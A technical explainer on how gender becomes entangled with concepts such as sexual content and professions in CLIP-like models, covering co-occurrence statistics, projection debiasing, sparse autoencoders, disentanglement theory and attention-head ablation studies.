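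## What it means for two concepts to be entangled

Two concepts are entangled in a model if nobody can read, change or remove one without affecting the other. Researchers use the word for four situations: captions mention the two concepts together, the concepts' directions in the embedding overlap, one attention head or sparse feature carries both, or the definition of one includes the other. Each requires different evidence, and separating the concepts better inside the model would fix only some of them.

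| What overlaps | Evidence for women and sexual content | Would better internal separation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence in the data | Sexual captions accompany pictures of women more often than chance predicts | It leaves the data as they are, but can limit what the model takes from them |
| Directions in the embedding | The two directions still overlap when the test pictures are balanced | Yes, if the model also encodes what distinguishes the concepts |
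| A head or feature | Ablating it changes the model's behaviour on both concepts | Yes, by splitting it or using other components |
| The definition | A perfect annotator labels a woman and an equally undressed man differently | No, people have to change the rule |

### Overlap in the data and in the definition

Co-occurrence is a matter of counting. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

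$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose 40 per cent of the pictures in a dataset show women and 5 per cent have a sexual caption. If the two were unrelated, 2 per cent of the pictures would show women and have a sexual caption. If the real figure is 4 per cent, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A PMI of zero would mean no link. Girrbach and colleagues used this measure to find the topics most typical of each group in LAION-400M. The topics included beauty pageants and pregnancy for white women, and ice hockey and auto racing for white men.

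Counts of how often two concepts appear together in the training data do not show what a model has learned. In two early versions of Stable Diffusion, these counts explained about 64 per cent of the variation in gender bias between words, a share similar to that in CLIP, and for some words the model's bias was the opposite of the data's. Frequent co-occurrence also does not force a model to merge two concepts. A dataset with many sexual pictures of women also contains millions of ordinary ones, and the contrastive loss rewards a model for distinguishing the two kinds.

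When two concepts overlap by definition, the overlap is visible in the written rule. Sightengine's "visibly undressed" class covers naked women who hide their chest, buttocks and pubic area, and naked men who hide only their buttocks and pubic area. Meta's rule for Facebook and Instagram prohibited images of female nipples except in cases such as breastfeeding and gender confirmation surgery, according to Popular Science's *Facebook and Instagram might revamp their nudity policies*. In January 2023 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts and found that the company's policies disproportionately affect women and LGBTQI+ users. The Board objected that the nudity rule assumes a binary view of gender and requires moderators to make quick, subjective judgements of a person's sex, Euronews (2023) reported. A model with perfectly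 separate representations of gender and nudity would apply such a rule more accurately, but the rule would still depend on gender.

### Overlap inside the model

Researchers need a direction for each concept before they can measure how much the directions overlap. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied two older image classifiers, using celebrity photographs with labels such as "beard" and "necktie". For each concept, they started with a direction that was, in effect, the difference between the network's average responses to photographs with and without the label. Labels that often appeared together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar directions.

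This overlap may come from the photographs used to measure it. Most people wearing neckties in the collection are men, so the "necktie" direction includes whatever distinguishes men from women. The "beard" direction does too, so the two would overlap even in a network that represented beards, neckties and gender separately. A fair test for overlap between women and unsafe content needs equal shares of women and men among both the safe and the unsafe pictures.

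Erogullari and colleagues then refitted all the directions together, penalizing any pair that was not orthogonal (at right angles). The directions became almost perfectly orthogonal and still distinguished pictures with a concept from those without it nearly as well as before. An engineer could then add a necktie to a generated face with less risk of adding a moustache. But if the penalty is too strong, the directions become orthogonal but meaningless. Orthogonality is also the wrong goal for concepts that overlap in meaning, such as "woman" and "female nudity".

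It is harder to show that two concepts share a component, because a feature that responds to both women and nudity might matter for only one of them. The best evidence comes from ablating the component and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising both. The final embedding can also look more entangled than the parts that produce it. *AEIOU* (2024), a defence against unsafe prompts for image generators, relies on the observation that some attention heads in CLIP's text encoder separate harmless from unsafe prompts more clearly than the final embedding does. In the final embedding, a harmful and a harmless sentence about similar objects can lie close together.

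A learned representation of sexual content can be gendered. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several learned directions for the concept "sexual" in an image generator and labels one group of them "explicit female nudity". The word closest to the first direction in that group was a woman's first name, "kaitlyn", followed by "nudes" and "nude". The group also includes a direction described as general nudity while bathing or swimming, so its label is narrower than its contents. Removing the direction closest to "kaitlyn" could also affect harmless pictures of women, but the list of words does not show by how much.

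Sparse autoencoders can themselves create features that mix two concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from two concepts, one of which appeared only alongside the other, a fifth of the time. An autoencoder with room for only one feature learned the more common concept with the rarer one mixed in at about a quarter of the strength, because this reduced its average reconstruction error. When the concepts were correlated but each could also appear alone, an autoencoder with room for both learned them separately.

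In real language models, Chanin and colleagues found much more of this mixing in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, though some remained with 65,536. They did not test CLIP, but a feature combining "woman" and "nudity" could still reflect the autoencoder's limited size, even if CLIP separates the two.

### Removing a direction by projection

The simplest attempt to disentangle two concepts is projection. For an embedding $e$ and a direction $u$, both of length one, projection subtracts the part of $e$ that lies along $u$:

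$$e'=e-(e\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose $u$ represents unsafe content, and the embeddings of "woman" and "man" have cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 with it. A filter with a threshold of 0.35 flags "woman", though nothing about the concept is sexual. After projecting out $u$, both embeddings have a cosine of 0 with it. The cosine between an embedding $e$ and its projected version is $\sqrt{1-(e\cdot u)^2}$, which is 0.917 for "woman" and 0.995 for "man". The projection therefore rotates the embedding of "woman" by about 24 degrees and that of "man" by about 6.

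This cannot repair the filter, because projecting every image's embedding in the same way also gives pornography a cosine of 0, and the filter then detects nothing. A better option is to remove gender from the filter's unsafe phrase and leave the image embeddings unchanged. Suppose "woman" and "man" have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and let $g$ be the direction from "man" to "woman". Removing $g$ from $u$ gives both words a cosine of 0.28 with the new unsafe direction, which is below the threshold.

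The drawback is that the new direction has a cosine of only 0.88 with the old one. A pornographic picture with a cosine of 0.5 with $u$ and 0.3 with $g$ would have a cosine of 0.41 with the new direction. The calculation also equalises only two words, and photographs of women and men may differ along other directions.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied projection to CLIP's text embeddings. They placed the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" in the columns of a matrix $A$ and removed everything the columns span:

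$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Because a few prompts may describe gender poorly, they also proposed a calibrated version. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$. The matrix $P$ should stay close to $P_0$ while bringing the two sentences in each pair together:

$$\min_P\;\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

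Here $S$ is the set of pairs and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The solution has a closed form, so the method needs no training or labelled images.

One test asked CLIP whether celebrities had blond or dark hair, a task in which gender can mislead the model. The usual measure is accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, later repeated the test on other versions of CLIP while developing a method that edits sparse features instead. The table shows the worst group's accuracy in per cent:

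| Study and model | Original CLIP | Projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 82.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Guimard and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Guimard and colleagues, ViT-L/14 (larger images) | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.4 |

Plain projection made little difference or did harm, while calibration helped in all four cases, though barely in one. The large drop for ResNet-50 may be unreliable. Chuang and colleagues report the same three projection results for a different model in another test, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

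Results for image search were less consistent. Guimard and colleagues ran queries such as "a photo of a criminal" on FairFace and measured the gender imbalance of the results with MaxSkew. Projection halved the imbalance for ViT-L/14, from 0.326 to 0.164, but raised it for ViT-B/16, from 0.346 to 0.521. With calibration, the ViT-B/16 score was even higher, at 0.596. A projection that works on one CLIP model therefore may not work on another.

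For image generation, Chuang and colleagues used the sentence pairs without the initial projection, because they wanted to balance women and men rather than erase gender. People labelled 500 images of 20 professions from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and another 500 made with the edited text embeddings. The average imbalance fell from the equivalent of an 83–17 split between the genders to about 76–24, so most professions presumably remained far from even.

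### What projection costs and what it leaves

Guimard and colleagues also measured how much of a sentence's meaning remains after projection. For 100 professions, they edited the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a female doctor" and compared them with the original embedding of "a photo of a doctor". The average cosine similarity was only 0.415 after projection, compared with 0.878 after SEM. Projection also moved the female and male versions of a profession further apart, lowering the cosine similarity between them from 0.956 to 0.916.

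Much of this loss probably comes from the choice of what to remove. The prompt "a photo of a male" describes a photograph of a person as well as a gender. Chuang and colleagues found cosines of 0.77 to 0.85 between gender prompts and the hair-colour labels they wanted to keep. By the formula above, if a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with an embedding, removing it produces an embedding that has a cosine of 0.6 with the original. Removing only the difference between two gender prompts would preserve most of what they have in common.

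*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), which introduced SFID, points out that editing only the text embeddings leaves bias in the image encoder or in a caption-writing decoder. That bias matters for a chatbot that receives CLIP's image embeddings directly. It matters less for a filter that compares images with a phrase, because once a direction is removed from the phrase's embedding, the image's component along that direction no longer affects their dot product.

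Even a perfect projection removes only the chosen direction, and information about gender can remain in other directions. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig*, using older word embeddings from which the gender direction had been removed for every word that was not explicitly gendered. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male of these words, judged by the original embeddings, and sorted them into two clusters with an algorithm, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender lean of 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent.

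The arithmetic explains why so much survives. Projection changes the dot product of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ as follows:

$$a'\cdot b'=a\cdot b-(a\cdot u)(b\cdot u)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.6, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction. Projecting out the gender direction lowers their dot product by only 0.04, which leaves a cosine of 0.58 after rescaling. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can use these neighbours to recover the stereotype.

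Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide bias. This holds for stereotypes about professions, but their word list also included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are linked to women partly by meaning. An embedding that lost this link would be worse, so being able to recover gender is not always a fault. Their result also concerns words, and their classifier could draw curved boundaries, which a simple cosine filter cannot. In the closest parallel for CLIP, Zhao and colleagues found that a linear classifier still recovered gender from faces after SFID had neutralised 100 coordinates.

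### A score for disentanglement

Guimard and colleagues proposed a direct measure of how far two concepts are mixed. They wrote 4,000 sentences by combining 20 templates, 100 professions and two genders, so that every profession appeared equally often with "male" and "female". A linear classifier learned to recognise the profession from a sentence's embedding, giving one score for each of the 100 professions. Another classifier then had to guess the gender from those 100 scores alone. The disentanglement score compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that reads gender directly from the embedding:

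$$D=1-\frac{\text{accuracy from profession scores}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy from the embedding}-\text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means that the profession scores reveal nothing about gender, and 0 means that they reveal as much as the embedding does. With invented accuracies of 0.93 and 0.98, and chance at 0.5, $D$ is $1-0.43/0.48$, or about 0.10. The researchers ran the same test for race, with seven categories, and repeated both tests on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their published accuracies give these scores:

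| | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sparse features | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Sparse features scored higher in every comparison, but the separation was far from complete. The profession scores computed from them still predicted gender with 80 per cent accuracy for ViT-B/16 and 75 per cent for ViT-L/14.

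A low $D$ does not show that the profession classifier relies on gender. The classifier recognised almost every profession correctly, and gender did not help predict profession in the balanced sentences. $D$ can still be low because 100 weighted sums of the same embedding can retain a lot of information that isn't needed to identify the profession. The autoencoder spreads each embedding over 16,384 features, which makes it easier to find weights that exclude gender information, so some of the improvement may come from the number of features alone. Comparing it with an untrained network of the same width would show how much.

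The scores cover gender, race and profession in text, and none of the sentences described anything unsafe. The sentences also state the person's gender, so the scores do not measure whether "doctor" on its own is associated with men. To study a filter, researchers could replace the professions with matched safe and unsafe descriptions of women and men, then test how well the filter's score predicts gender when the content is the same. Other measures might rank the representations differently, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that disentanglement metrics do not always agree.

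### Why data alone cannot settle the matter

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no such method can find the right concepts without further assumptions. The theorem applies to data generated by two or more independent factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$. There are infinitely many ways to transform these factors into new ones with exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones.

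Two independent factors that both follow the standard bell curve provide a simple example. Define two new factors from them:

$$a=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $a$ and $b$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so someone who has only the images can describe them equally well with $z_1$ and $z_2$ or with $a$ and $b$. If $z_1$ is a person's pose and $z_2$ is the lighting, $a$ and $b$ each mix pose and lighting, and the images alone are not enough to tell which pair is the natural one.

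Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem covers independent factors, but women and sexual content are correlated in web data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied correlated factors, such as body height and foot length. Their models are built on the assumption that the internal factors are independent, so a model that kept height and foot length separate would generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a model can fit correlated data perfectly only if its factors are entangled. In their experiments with 4,260 models, the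 usual methods mixed correlated factors.

Neither proof shows that CLIP must entangle women with sexual content. CLIP does not assume independent factors, and its captions provide some supervision because they often name the woman, the swimsuit or the sexual act. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues is more relevant to sparse autoencoders, but these rely on the further assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one embedding. If that is roughly true, they can separate the concepts. Researchers still have to check against labelled examples whether a feature stands for nudity alone or for nudity and women together.

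Träuble and colleagues used a small number of labels to correct entangled models after training. They also reduced the entanglement by training on pairs of images that differed in only a few factors. For women and unsafe content, suitable pairs would show the same person in different clothes, as in SOBEM, or a woman and a man in the same clothes and pose.

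## Finding gender bias in attention heads

If a few components of CLIP's image encoder produced most of its gender bias, an engineer could change those and leave the rest of the model alone. Attention heads are natural candidates because a few dozen of them in the last four layers make most of the direct contribution to the image embedding. Two research teams, using different pictures and methods, traced gender bias in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 model to the same head. Removing that head corrects some mistakes about women, but most of the measured bias remains.

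### How TextSpan describes a head

Gandelsman and colleagues describe heads in words with an algorithm called TextSpan. It uses their decomposition of the image embedding, in which head $h$ of layer $l$ contributes the vector $c=P\,a_{l,h}$. The dot product of $c$ with a sentence's embedding measures how much the head adds to the match between picture and sentence. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution $c_k$ to each image $k$.
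2. Embed a pool of candidate sentences (ChatGPT wrote 3,498 of them) and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
3. Compute each sentence's dot product with every $c_k$, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
4. Subtract that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from the other sentences, then return to step 3.

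The aim is a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ that explains as much as possible of the variation in the head's output:

$$V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar c)\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of images, $\bar c$ is the head's average output, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along the chosen sentences. Finding the best set directly would take too long, so TextSpan adds the best remaining sentence at each step.

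In an invented example, a head's output varies in only two dimensions. Its outputs for four photographs, with the average subtracted, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number is positive for women and negative for men, and the second is positive for people who smile.

| Sentence | Embedding | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a woman" | (1, 0) | 9 | 0 |
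| "a smiling woman" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| "a smiling person" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

TextSpan picks "a photo of a woman" first. Subtracting that direction leaves little of "a smiling woman", so TextSpan picks "a smiling person" second. A sentence with the embedding (−1, 0), such as "a photo of a man", would have tied for first. The label therefore shows that the head distinguishes women from men, but not that it favours either.

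The descriptions capture most of what the heads contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of every head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto 60 sentences, and averaged out everything else. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3 to 72.8 per cent.

Some heads, however, have no clear theme. One head's first three sentences are about dogs, a bridge and the letter R. Such a head may have no single role, the pool may lack a sentence that fits it, or the head may make sense only together with others. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), researchers labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest. They found lower entanglement scores for ViT-L/14 models (0.34 to 0.36) than for smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54).

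Head 2 of layer 21 (L21H2) in ViT-L/14 has an obvious link to gender. Its first two sentences are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", followed by sentences about children, dogs and a baby. The numbering starts at zero, so the last layer is L23.

### Four heads out of 384

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) searched the same model's 384 heads for gender and age bias, using photographs from Meta's FACET dataset. They dropped ten categories that CLIP predicted too often, such as "student" and "runner", which left 25,416 images of 42 professions. CLIP named the right profession for 64.30 per cent of these images.

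For each profession, the researchers counted which labels CLIP gave to women and to men, and measured the difference with Cramér's V. With two groups, this is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $O$ is the number of women or men who received a given label, and $E$ is the number expected if gender made no difference. $V$ is 0 if women and men receive the same mix of labels, and 1 if they never receive the same label. Nineteen professions showed a significant gender difference. Only 55 images in the whole set showed people labelled non-binary, and no profession had more than ten, so the tests cover only women and men.

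To find suspect heads, Yasser and colleagues wrote five phrases for each profession and demographic group, such as "Woman", "Feminine face" and "She", and averaged their embeddings. They also averaged each head's output over all images of a profession. They marked a head as suspect if its average output for at least one profession was clearly more similar to one group's text than to any other group's, and was also related to the profession's text. Each condition had a threshold. The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds, ablated the heads that each pair selected, and kept the pair that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy.

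This ranking never compares women with men in the same job, so it could flag a head merely because the head's response to a nurse's uniform resembles the word "woman". Confirming that a head contributes to the bias requires ablating it and checking whether the bias falls.

The search produced four gender heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. For comparison, Yasser and colleagues ablated four random heads from the same layers (two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23) and repeated this ten times. Without this control, a drop in bias might only mean that removing any heads from these late layers makes the model's decisions less clear-cut.

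| | Accuracy | Gender bias ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four suspect heads ablated | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads ablated (average) | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

The drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random runs, so these heads differ from typical heads in the same layers. But the drop is only 5 per cent of the original bias, and only about 107 more of the 25,416 images are classified correctly.

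Yasser and colleagues describe the overall score of 0.381 as an average over the professions with a significant difference. But only two professions have a $V$ above 0.381, and the fifth-highest is 0.255, so the average of all 19 cannot exceed about 0.28. The score may instead come from one table that pools all professions. If so, part of it reflects the real shares of women and men in each job, which a perfect classifier would reproduce.

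### Doctors and nurses

The original CLIP model labelled 78.2 per cent of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4 per cent as doctors. It also labelled slightly more male doctors as nurses than as doctors. So CLIP has trouble telling the two professions apart in general, and much more trouble when the doctor is a woman.

| Heads ablated | Women labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | $V$ |
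|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 13.4% | 39.4% | 37.2% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 | 60.9% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 0.237 |
| L21H2 | 74.3% | 14.0% | 39.4% | 36.7% | 0.355 |
| L21H10 | 73.7% | 16.2% | 38.9% | 37.8% | 0.356 |
| L22H14 | 78.8% | 13.4% | 39.4% | 36.7% | 0.402 |
| All four | 55.3% | 29.6% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 0.212 |

Removing only L23H4 nearly doubled the share of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly. Of the 179 women, the number labelled as nurses fell from 140 to 109, and the number labelled as doctors rose from 24 to 47. Most of the predictions that changed from nurse thus went to the correct profession. If the ablation had only added noise, they would have scattered over the other labels.

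Yasser and colleagues attribute 87 per cent of the improvement to L23H4, because changing it alone lowered $V$ by 0.162 and changing all four heads together lowered it by 0.187. But the four separate changes add up to a reduction of 0.246, more than the combined effect, so the heads' contributions overlap and 87 per cent is not a true share. L23H4 still had by far the largest effect of any single head.

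L21H2 has the clearest gender label but little effect here, so a head with a clear label isn't necessarily important for a particular decision. The table may understate L21H2's effect, because the ablation changes only what a head adds directly to the embedding, and a later head such as L23H4 may use information that L21H2 supplied.

Removing all four heads weakened CLIP's link between women and nursing. This lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the link had helped CLIP recognise them, but raised accuracy on doctors, where the link had caused errors. Of the 19 professions with significant gender bias, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same.

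The gap can also narrow because accuracy falls for men. Among craftspeople, ablating L23H4 raised accuracy for women from 31.6 to 39.2 per cent but lowered it for men from 41.5 to 38.6. There were 158 women and 598 men, so about 12 more women and 17 fewer men received the correct label.

Yasser and colleagues call ablation a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to remove bias, because removing a head that pushes predictions towards one gender can bias them towards the other.

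### Why the search failed for age

The same procedure selected three heads for age. Removing them barely lowered the overall age bias score, from 0.224 to 0.222, while removing random heads gave an average score of 0.226. The drop was this small even though the thresholds had again been chosen to make it as large as possible.

Guards showed the largest age difference. CLIP recognised 89.3 per cent of young guards but 44.8 per cent of older ones, and removing the three heads left the figure for older guards unchanged. That figure is imprecise because the collection contains only 29 older guards, of whom CLIP recognised 13. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 62 per cent, and recognising one more or one fewer guard would change the figure by over three percentage points.

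Yasser and colleagues suggest that many heads share the information behind age bias. Their ranking may also work poorly for age because it depends on phrases such as "Youth" and "Elder", and a head could respond to grey hair or wrinkles without closely matching either phrase. There was also less age bias to find, since only seven professions showed a significant difference.

L23H4 was also one of the three age heads. Removing the age heads lowered the gender score by 0.015, nearly as much as removing the four gender heads did, and Yasser and colleagues attribute this mainly to L23H4. Ablating L23H4 also slightly increased age bias among guards. Gender and age are thus entangled in this head, so removing it to change how CLIP treats women also changes how it treats people of different ages.

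### Comparing right and wrong answers

Yeo and colleagues found gender heads without using descriptions of gender. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, starts with pictures that contradict a stereotype, on the assumption that misleading heads do the most damage there. For each picture, it calculates how much each head adds to the match with one label $y$ rather than a rival label $\bar y$:

$$v_{l,h}=P\,a_{l,h}\cdot\big(g(y)-g(\bar y)\big)$$

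where $g$ is the text encoder. It records the head with the largest contribution to the decision and calculates how often each head comes first. It does this separately for pictures that CLIP classified wrongly and those it classified correctly. Heads that dominate the wrong answers more often than the right ones count as misleading, and heads with the opposite pattern count as useful.

The correction has two parts. Yeo and colleagues ablate the misleading heads. They then strengthen the useful heads by asking GPT-4o for visual differences between two professions and turning each difference into a direction $u$ of length one in the text embedding space. Each useful head's output $z$ becomes

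$$z'=z+(z\cdot u)\,u$$

which doubles its component along $u$. If a head already responds to the difference between a courtroom and an office, for example, this makes the difference count for more.

Their main gender test used GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of women and men in 177 occupations. Each occupation has a counterpart more typical of the other gender, such as flight attendant for pilot. The researchers used 25 occupations to choose the heads and tested the result on the other 152. The table shows the average accuracy gap between women and men, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for the ten occupations with the largest gaps in the original model, and the second is for all 152.

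| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Misleading heads ablated | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Useful heads strengthened | 18.2 / 10.7 | 24.8 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 10.6 |
| Both | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| Both steps on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |

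Strengthening the useful heads reduced the largest gaps far more than ablating the misleading ones, so much of the improvement comes from giving more weight to evidence about the job, and less from removing gender. Calibrated projection, a method from Chuang and colleagues, edits only the text embeddings and does not locate any heads. Across all occupations, it did slightly better than Locate-Then-Correct in the two larger models.

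The results for random heads suggest that the measure can mislead. In all three models, applying both steps to random heads reduced the largest gaps more than ablating the correctly located heads did. This may be partly because the ten occupations were those with the most extreme gaps in the original model, so almost any change to the predictions would shrink them. Damaging the model can also shrink a gap, because a classifier that guesses is equally inaccurate for everyone. The selection of extreme gaps is less of a problem in the figures for all occupations, where the random edits did little for ViT-H/14 and made ViT-L/14 worse.

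The overall figures are also noisy, because the test set has only about 34 pictures per occupation, or roughly 17 of each gender. An unbiased model with 80 per cent accuracy would still show an average gap of about 11 points if its errors were independent, because the measure counts chance differences in either direction. The pictures of women and men in an occupation may be similar enough to reduce this noise, but differences of a point or less between methods still mean little.

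There is better evidence for the choice of heads than for the measure. In ViT-L/14, the main misleading head was L23H4, which stands out in Yasser and colleagues' results. TextSpan's sentences for this head include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", as well as "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a young person", which fit its link to age. Ablating the heads chosen on GenderBias-VL also made face searches for words such as "evil" and "smart" more balanced in a different dataset, FairFace. The average MaxSkew fell from 0.301 to 0.262 in ViT-L/14 and from 0.313 to 0.168 in ViT-B/16, but only from 0.133 to 0.120 in ViT-H/14.

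### What a successful ablation establishes

If replacing one head's output changes CLIP's answers, CLIP must have been using something in that output. This is stronger evidence than training a classifier to read gender from an embedding, because CLIP might not use the information the classifier finds. Saying that the bias is located in the head is a further claim, which implies that little of the bias lies elsewhere and that the head does little else.

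L23H4 does not meet the first condition. With all four gender heads removed, CLIP still labelled 55 per cent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 37 per cent of male doctors, and 95 per cent of the overall score remained. The evidence supports the narrower claim that L23H4 is an important route by which a person's apparent gender affects which profession CLIP assigns them.

Yasser and colleagues' selection procedure also inflates their overall result to some extent, because they chose the thresholds using the same bias score and images that they then used to report success. They reply that the search only set thresholds, while separate similarity scores ranked the heads, and that random heads had no comparable effect. But the thresholds determine which heads are selected, and each random set was tested only once, whereas the selected heads were the best result of a long search. A fairer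 control would run the same search on random rankings, or choose the thresholds on half of the images and test on the rest.

Selection matters most for the claim about accuracy, because the search rejected every set of heads that lowered accuracy and so could not have shown a loss. Selection is a less likely explanation for L23H4's effect on female doctors, which is large and mostly shifted predictions to the correct label. It also can't explain why another team found the same head using different pictures.

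Random controls can also show how much of an apparent success any ablation would produce. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed background heads to improve the recognition of birds, they compared the result with the best of five random sets of ten heads. Accuracy in the worst-affected group was as follows:

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
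| Best random set | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Background heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-B/16, the best random set of heads achieved more than half of the gain. The best random set is a stricter baseline than the average of random sets, which Yasser and colleagues used.

A component that strongly affects the output may still be a poor place to intervene. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole layers of the chatbot LLaVA-1.5. They asked questions such as whether a photo showed a female doctor, swapped the gender in the question, and measured how much the answer depended on each layer's activity. They then weakened parts of six layers and checked whether bias fell. The correlation between the two results was only 0.33, and weakening part of the layer with the second-largest effect on the answer barely changed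 the bias.

With only six layers, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with anything from a clearly negative relationship to a strong positive one. The layer that barely responded is still a counterexample. In the same experiment, weakening the image encoder seemed to reduce bias, but it may only have made the chatbot worse at seeing the picture.

The second condition, that the head does little else, fails too, because L23H4 also carries information about age. In Yeo and colleagues' bird experiments, the heads that recognised the background were different from those that linked it to a type of bird, so they could remove the link and keep most of the information. For gender, they found that the same heads did both. Ablating them removes the bias but also removes information about gender, which a search for "a woman repairing a bicycle" needs. A whole head may be too large a unit to edit, which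 is why Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edit individual directions inside each head, known as singular vectors.

### Heads that respond to unsafe content

The same decomposition could show which heads link women to sexual content. Leaving normalisation aside, the difference in average similarity to a phrase such as "a pornographic photo" between harmless pictures of women ($W$) and men ($M$) is a sum over components:

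$$\big(\bar f_W-\bar f_M\big)\cdot g(T)=\sum_{l,h}P\big(\bar a^{W}_{l,h}-\bar a^{M}_{l,h}\big)\cdot g(T)+\dots$$

The bars show averages, and the dots show the much smaller direct contributions of the MLPs. A head with a large term in this sum would be a candidate for ablation. No published study appears to have done this for CLIP's image encoder, so nobody knows whether L23H4 contributes to the association.

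The closest work is *AEIOU*, which examines CLIP's text encoder. For each attention head, it calculates the direction that best separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones. One head separates violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but not sexual prompts, while another separates sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones.

The detector built on these directions averages the scores of all heads, and it classified 98.95 per cent of test prompts correctly. Many layers did nearly as well on their own, and the middle layers of CLIP were usually the best. Information about unsafe content is therefore present in many layers, and the model does not necessarily depend on a head that separates such prompts well. The researchers did not ablate heads one at a time and leave the roles of individual heads to future work.

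In one demonstration, they gradually subtracted the unsafe direction from every head while Stable Diffusion drew "a beautiful naked woman". The woman turned away, then covered herself, and finally appeared only from the shoulders up. In this example at least, reducing the unsafe content did not change her gender.

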